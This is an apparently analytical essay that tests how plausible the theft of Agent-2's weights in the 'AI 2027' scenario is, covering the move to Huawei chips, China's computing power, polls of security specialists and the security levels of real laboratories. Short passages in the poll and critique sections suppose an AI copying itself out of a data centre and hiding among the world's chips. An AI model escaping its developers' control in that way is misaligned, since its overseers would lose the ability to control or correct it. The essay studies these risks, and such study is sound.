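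| Milestone | On Nvidia chips like the owner's | On Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | Hours to days | Days to a few weeks |
| Efficient serving | Days to weeks | One to several months |
| Enough copies to matter | As soon as enough chips are free | As soon as enough chips are free and the software is efficient |

### The month in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project says in a footnote that DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over more chips of lower average quality. The chips come from different makers and are hard to connect efficiently, and those not made by Nvidia can't use CUDA. As a result, DeepCent's training code is complicated, slow and prone to failure.

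The authors expect Agent-2 itself to solve most of these problems, because solving them mainly takes effort and testing. They expect the Chinese project to use its chips almost as well as the American one "within a month or so".

Agent-2 would be well suited to this work. The scenario describes it as almost as good as the best human experts at research engineering, and a kernel is easy to test because a program can check its result and measure its speed. Thousands of copies could try different versions at once. DeepCent could run the first copies on its smuggled Nvidia chips and have them write the software for Huawei's, which would speed up the move to the new hardware.

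A month is plausible for serving Agent-2, especially as DeepSeek had worked out how to serve a large mixture-of-experts model on Ascend before the date of the fictional theft. But the footnote's claim also covers training, which is much harder on Chinese chips. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train a model, R2, on Ascend with help from Huawei engineers, but failed to complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that using Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware.

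OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China's AI self-reliance* reports that a team including Huawei has since used 910C chips to complete the post-training of V4 Pro. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has post-trained Agent-2 by August 2027, so this part of the story now has a real precedent, though V4 Pro is only about a third of the size of Agent-2. Matching American efficiency in all types of training within a month would still be a big improvement on anything Chinese laboratories have achieved with Huawei's chips.

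If the port took three months instead of one, the theft would be worth noticeably less. OpenBrain develops Agent-3 in March 2027, so by the time DeepCent finished, OpenBrain would have been using a much better model for about two months.

### Weights without the know-how

One objection to the theft scene is that DeepCent steals only the weights, which are just part of what makes a model useful. A laboratory's inference software may have taken years to develop. Research agents also need software that gives them tools, divides up their work and stores their notes. To improve the model, a thief needs training data and methods, and the experience to tell a promising result from a bug.

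In the scenario, spies China placed long ago would already have taken most of these things. Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees of a leading American laboratory have broad access to its research secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. He thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain important secrets.

This reply is convincing for Nvidia hardware, because the spies could take the same software that OpenBrain uses. It is weaker for Huawei's chips, since OpenBrain presumably has no Ascend code to steal. DeepCent has to rely on China's own experience there, which is considerable for serving large models, as DeepSeek's results show. But the R2 failure suggests that documents and expert help may not be enough for training.

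Stolen code also goes out of date. The scenario's spies steal code only "from time to time", so they may miss the latest version of a program that changes daily. The final theft can fill some gaps because the inference servers hold the software that runs Agent-2. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect delays and lower efficiency, but not to expect the stolen weights to be nearly useless.

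### Whether the thief has enough computing power

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same calculating speed. In *AI 2027*, China has about three million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. By the time of the theft, two million are at a single site beside the Tianwan nuclear power station.

No known Chinese site comes close to the capacity of the fictional Tianwan site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, uses satellite images of cooling equipment and estimates of chip sales. It estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee,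 the world's largest AI data centre, and 4 per cent of Tianwan's. The study found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Yet a site of this size could run many copies of Agent-2. Producing a token takes about two calculations per active parameter, or 400 billion for a model with 200 billion active parameters. An H100 can do about a thousand trillion calculations a second at 16 bits. If the software achieved 10 per cent of that speed, each H100-equivalent would produce 250 tokens a second and the whole site about 20 million, enough for 400,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. If badly tuned software achieved only 1 per cent, the site could still run 40,000 copies. Very long conversations would reduce both numbers, perhaps by several times,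 but *AI 2027* mentions only "thousands" of Agent-2 researchers at OpenBrain.

DeepCent could also spread the copies across many smaller data centres, because a few hundred chips can serve Agent-2 efficiently. The theft wouldn't give DeepCent more chips, though, and the shortage would limit experiments and training much more than running the copies. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run its AI researchers and 25 per cent for the experiments they design.

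This agrees with the scenario's account of August 2027. DeepCent has deployed and improved Agent-2, but its research advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. (The scenario also has AI speeding up research 10 times in China and 25 times in America, a ratio of 40 per cent.) The theft has still helped China, which is now two months behind, compared with six in mid-2026.

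The scenario gives China 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, OpenBrain 20 per cent, and American companies together 70 per cent. *America and China*, an essay by the China analyst Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, estimates the same seven-to-one ratio between the two countries for late 2026. But the gap may widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia ships the equivalent of 23 million. The shortage also affects prices. Fortune (2026) reported in April that DeepSeek expected to make V4 Pro cheaper once Huawei produced more Ascend 950s.

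China can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on a South China Morning Post article, puts this remote capacity at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. DeepCent probably wouldn't want to run a stolen American model on machines that a foreign cloud company controls, but Chinese companies could move ordinary work abroad and free their chips at home for Agent-2.

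How much of this power DeepCent could use depends as much on politics as on technology. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI companies and gives DeepCent almost all their chips. If the US has seven times China's computing power, and its leading company owns two-sevenths of the US total, as OpenBrain does, China would have to pool practically all its chips to reach half the leader's computing power. If DeepCent got only half of China's chips, it would have a quarter of OpenBrain's computing power, and its research would probably advance at well under half the pace.

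## What security specialists say about the depiction

Published opinion on thefts like the theft of Agent-2 is mostly about whether a state could steal a laboratory's weights at all, and very little is about whether the thieves could finish in two hours.

### The polls behind the scenario

Dean used two polls of people at AI security events. FAR.Labs, a Berkeley workspace for AI safety researchers, hosted both. On Saturday 16 November 2024, 27 of the 30 people at a workshop session responded to three statements:

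| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 (15%) | 2 (7%) |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the government helps | 17 (63%) | 5 (19%) | 5 (19%) |
| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, a whole AI project could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 (22%) | 6 (22%) | 15 (56%) |

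These 27 people had chosen to spend a Saturday on AI security, so they probably worry about theft more than their colleagues do. Even if they had been a random sample of security professionals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first result would run from about 59 to 89 per cent.

The 78 per cent is also the share of respondents who agreed, not the probability of a theft. Someone who thinks a theft is 55 per cent likely and someone who is certain of it would both agree with the statement. A theft in December 2029, almost three years after the one in *AI 2027*, would still make the statement true. Since only two respondents disagreed, the poll is reasonable evidence that people who work on the problem expect a state to succeed, but it is poor evidence for any particular date.

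The second poll took place over Zoom on 23 January 2025, with ten participants. They estimated probabilities, which are more informative than agreement:

| Event | Estimate |
|---|---|
| If a state steals frontier weights from the US in 2027, the US government finds out in under a month | 46.9% |
| OpenAI's Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, meets SL5 before 2028 | 41.5% |
| If the US government learns that China has stolen an AI with top marks on a hacking test, it gets security to SL5 within six months | 32.8% |
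| A US government project with 200 top researchers has at least one spy or coerced person among them, despite efforts to avoid this | 51.0% |
| The same for a Chinese project | 31.7% |

Dean doesn't say whether these figures are means or medians. The 90 per cent response rate suggests that only nine of the ten people answered, although Dean refers to ten. If the figures are means, one person switching from 0 to 100 would change a result by at least ten percentage points, so the decimal places are not meaningful.

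Compared with the first estimate, the scenario's account of what follows the Agent-2 theft looks optimistic. OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House, but the participants thought it slightly more likely than not that the government would still know nothing a month later. Dean raised their estimate of the chance of the government finding out within a month a little, and so expects it to, because the government in the scenario watches AI closely. Dean also raised the estimate for SL5 before 2028, and has OpenBrain reach that level at the end of 2027.

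The estimate for spies fits the scenario better. If each of the 200 researchers is equally and independently likely to be compromised, a 51 per cent chance that at least one is compromised implies a chance of about 0.36 per cent per person. Dean starts from 0.5 per cent for ordinary employees, who go through less vetting.

The participants also considered an AI that copies itself out of an SL4 data centre. They thought it would need to solve hacking problems that take a top human team about 300 days. Dean expects OpenBrain's best AI to manage problems of about 24 hours in April 2027, and gives it a 1 per cent chance of getting out. This is a reason to find the human theft more believable than an AI escape at that date, at least from an SL4 data centre.

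None of the published questions in either poll was about how long the copying would take. A participant who expected thieves to need three months to send out the weights could still have answered every question in the scenario's favour.

### Whether China would steal only once

In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of Agent-2 but never those of its successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4. One commenter called this naive, though they admitted having studied the subject less than the AI Futures Project had. The attacker is a determined state that already has insiders and knows how OpenBrain develops its models, so the commenter saw little reason why it would succeed only once. The commenter also thought China could imitate the models by training on their answers.

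One of the scenario's writers replied that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and that the decision had been a toss-up. The writer gave two main reasons for leaving it out:

- After the first theft, OpenBrain and the US government can quickly and fairly cheaply make another one harder, and above all slower to prepare.
- China is only two or three months behind during 2027, so a second theft would gain it too little to justify the higher cost.

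These reasons reinforce each other. OpenBrain's new limits on outgoing data are meant to make a theft take more than three months. By the time the thieves finished copying the model, it would be three months old, and China would have something about as good. But a 4-bit copy could get through the same limits in 22.5 or 45 days, which might gain the thieves a few weeks. A second theft would then be well worth the trouble, because in August 2027 AI speeds up OpenBrain's research 25 times, so three weeks are worth more than a year of research at the ordinary pace.

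Greenblatt thought China would probably have stolen the full weights again, and he was more confident that it would have obtained the skills a later model had acquired through reinforcement learning. His main reason was his growing doubt about upload limits, though he still found a single theft plausible. He also noted that OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so two thefts would mean losing two of the three. In that time, China could fit in only a few operations that last months.

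The scenario also relies on advance warning to stop a slow second theft. According to a footnote, the new limits would not guarantee protection against a billion-dollar operation with 1,000 experts. US intelligence agencies are nevertheless confident that they would know beforehand if China were preparing one, because they inspect the data centres and have their spies on high alert. Their failure to prevent the first theft is a reason to doubt that confidence.

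Both sides of this argument accept that Agent-2 could be stolen quickly. They disagree about what happens after OpenBrain closes the fast connections, when even a successful theft would take weeks.

### Whether the scene makes theft too easy

In the scenario, the attackers have an insider with the right access, an exit without a cap and a slow response from OpenBrain, all on the same morning. A state that has prepared for years can wait for such a morning, so the theft is more plausible than the odds for any single morning would suggest. If each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance, all three would coincide only about half the time.

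Few of the specialists who have spoken publicly about weight theft discuss details such as the scene's number of servers, its 1 GB/s limit or its two-hour total. The general weakness of laboratories' security has received much more attention.

*Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’*, a software developer's month-by-month critique of the scenario, objects mainly to the speed of AI progress. Its entry for February 2027, the month of the theft, is about OpenBrain's dominance of the market instead. The developer does doubt that Agent-2 could escape by itself, because so few servers could run it that their administrators would surely notice. A reply to the post estimates that one copy needs only about one ten-millionth of the world's AI chips, so there would be many possible hiding places. Neither the post nor the reply discusses how the weights would get out of OpenBrain.

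Laboratories have some reason to think that outsiders underestimate their security. One Anthropic employee's personal impression was that the company is highly protected against the groups its security standard covers. These include employees of partner companies who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. The insider in the Agent-2 theft does have authorised access, so the employee's impression doesn't apply to that scene.

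A remark by Thiergart in May 2025 suggests the scene may make the theft look harder than it would be. She said researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops, though she expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres. If a copy of Agent-2 were on such a machine, the attackers wouldn't need 25 protected servers or a key. A 2.5 TB file is large for a laptop but fits on the biggest laptop drives.

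People who have inspected data centres also tend to think a state could easily steal model weights. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a year of research by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. They visited a large technology company's data centre with former US special forces soldiers who specialise in cyberespionage. They concluded that neither the data centres nor the laboratories could stop a state from stealing weights.

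A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises about two weaknesses that would allow the theft of model weights. Somebody had reported one of them on the company's internal Slack, but it went unaddressed for months. OpenAI replied that it wasn't entirely clear what the claims referred to and that they seemed outdated. The public version of the Harrises' report leaves out the details, so outsiders can't check whether either weakness would have allowed a fast theft.

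Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already reached Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's intelligence services were far more capable. This is a good argument that China could steal model weights, but it gives little evidence of how quickly, because Nvidia's designs are not a multi-terabyte file on protected servers.

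### Whether any laboratory could withstand a state

In 2024 Greenblatt argued with a pseudonymous commenter, a former security professional, about whether "state-proof" security is possible. Greenblatt used the term to mean security under which one of China's three highest-priority cyber operations of the year would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. He considered this roughly equivalent to SL5.

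The commenter replied that nobody could expect to protect a file in use against such an effort for two years, for three reasons:

- RAND's list of measures leaves out many standard spying techniques.
- Even perfect enforcement of a security policy helps only if the policy itself is right, and nobody can be sure of having written the right one.
- Companies would never accept the isolation and the control over suppliers that RAND asks for. In the commenter's experience, organisations that reject a necessary measure usually adopt an inadequate substitute and treat it as equivalent.

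Part of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding. The commenter first took "top three priority" to mean a priority for the entire Chinese state, as important as its survival. Greenblatt explained that he meant the top three cyberattacks, but the commenter still thought two years was unrealistic.

Greenblatt's standard is also much stricter than the one in the scenario. Dean's version of SL5 requires a 95 per cent chance of stopping an attempt that lasts under two months. If a laboratory met that requirement exactly and faced twelve such independent attempts in a row over two years, it would have a 54 per cent chance of keeping its weights. OpenBrain could therefore meet Dean's definition of SL5 without being state-proof by Greenblatt's definition.

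Later work on SL5 partly supports both sides. The 2026 draft standard includes strict isolation, so the idea is no longer a non-starter, though no laboratory has yet shown that it can work under those conditions. But Thiergart, who co-leads the group behind the draft, said in 2025 that there was no time to move the supply chain to the US or to hire only American citizens, and she wanted other controls to compensate. The commenter would probably see this as the kind of substitution they had warned about, although compensating controls can work well.

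The commenter could be right about two years even if the two-hour theft is impossible. A hard limit on outgoing data might prevent anyone from taking the weights in a morning but still fail against a state that spends eighteen months finding a way around it.

### The security level that laboratories have reached

The scenario rates OpenBrain's security at SL3, which can be compared with several estimates for real companies, though none comes from a published audit. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much lower and perhaps a few working on parts of SL4. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman guessed in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, and found Google DeepMind's statement that it had implemented SL2 credible.

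Stein-Perlman was more critical of Anthropic, whose standard excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. The exclusion probably covers many employees. An outside attacker who hacks one of their accounts gains the same access, so the exclusion also weakens protection against outsiders.

By 2026 the estimates had risen. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the frontier companies' security at roughly SL3. In the newest estimate, reported by the Financial Times on 4 December 2026, security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Zougkalas (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, attributes the newspaper's information to two people who know the results.

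The table compares these estimates with Dean's forecast for OpenBrain, which uses decimals to show progress between levels. The values for 2025 lie on a straight line between Dean's figures for December 2024 and December 2025.

| Date | Forecast for OpenBrain | Estimate for real companies | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2.4 | Most between SL2 and SL3 | Thiergart |
| August 2025 | 2.5 | OpenAI slightly above SL2 | Stein-Perlman |
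| 2026 | 2.7 to 3.3 | Roughly SL3 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Sources of the Financial Times |

Dean's forecast has held up well, and if anything it was slightly too optimistic about the defenders. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". If Dean is right that restricting fast outgoing connections is the hardest part of reaching that level, those restrictions might be what the companies still lack. But Anthropic already had some limits on outgoing data in 2025, and a single overall grade can't show which measures are missing.

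Anthropic disputes the assessments, saying that RAND carried them out without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection is fair, because an outsider can't see how a company separates its administrators' roles or where it has capped its connections. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report.

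Anthropic's own statements are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. In its August 2026 risk report, the company still described two groups as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer could stop either group. Anthropic therefore does not claim that it could prevent an operation like the one against Agent-2.

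*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry protect weights against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4 as the level of security to meet. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework recommended about SL4 only for models that do almost all AI research without people, and about SL3 for slightly less capable models. Agent-2 still works alongside human researchers, so a company following DeepMind's framework would have little reason to protect it better than OpenBrain does.

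Break-ins in 2026 also fit a level near SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that in September researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. As with the Cathedral intrusion, gaining access is still far from copying the weights.

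OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to improve their security by recruiting former intelligence staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). This should help most against spies and coerced employees, whom technical controls handle badly.

The measures Rosen says are missing are more expensive. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access, all of which could slow research. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and its experts. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, goes further and thinks the laboratories should "be required to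 do a lot more". In 2024, most of the Berkeley participants already doubted that any company would reach SL5 without legal pressure and government help.
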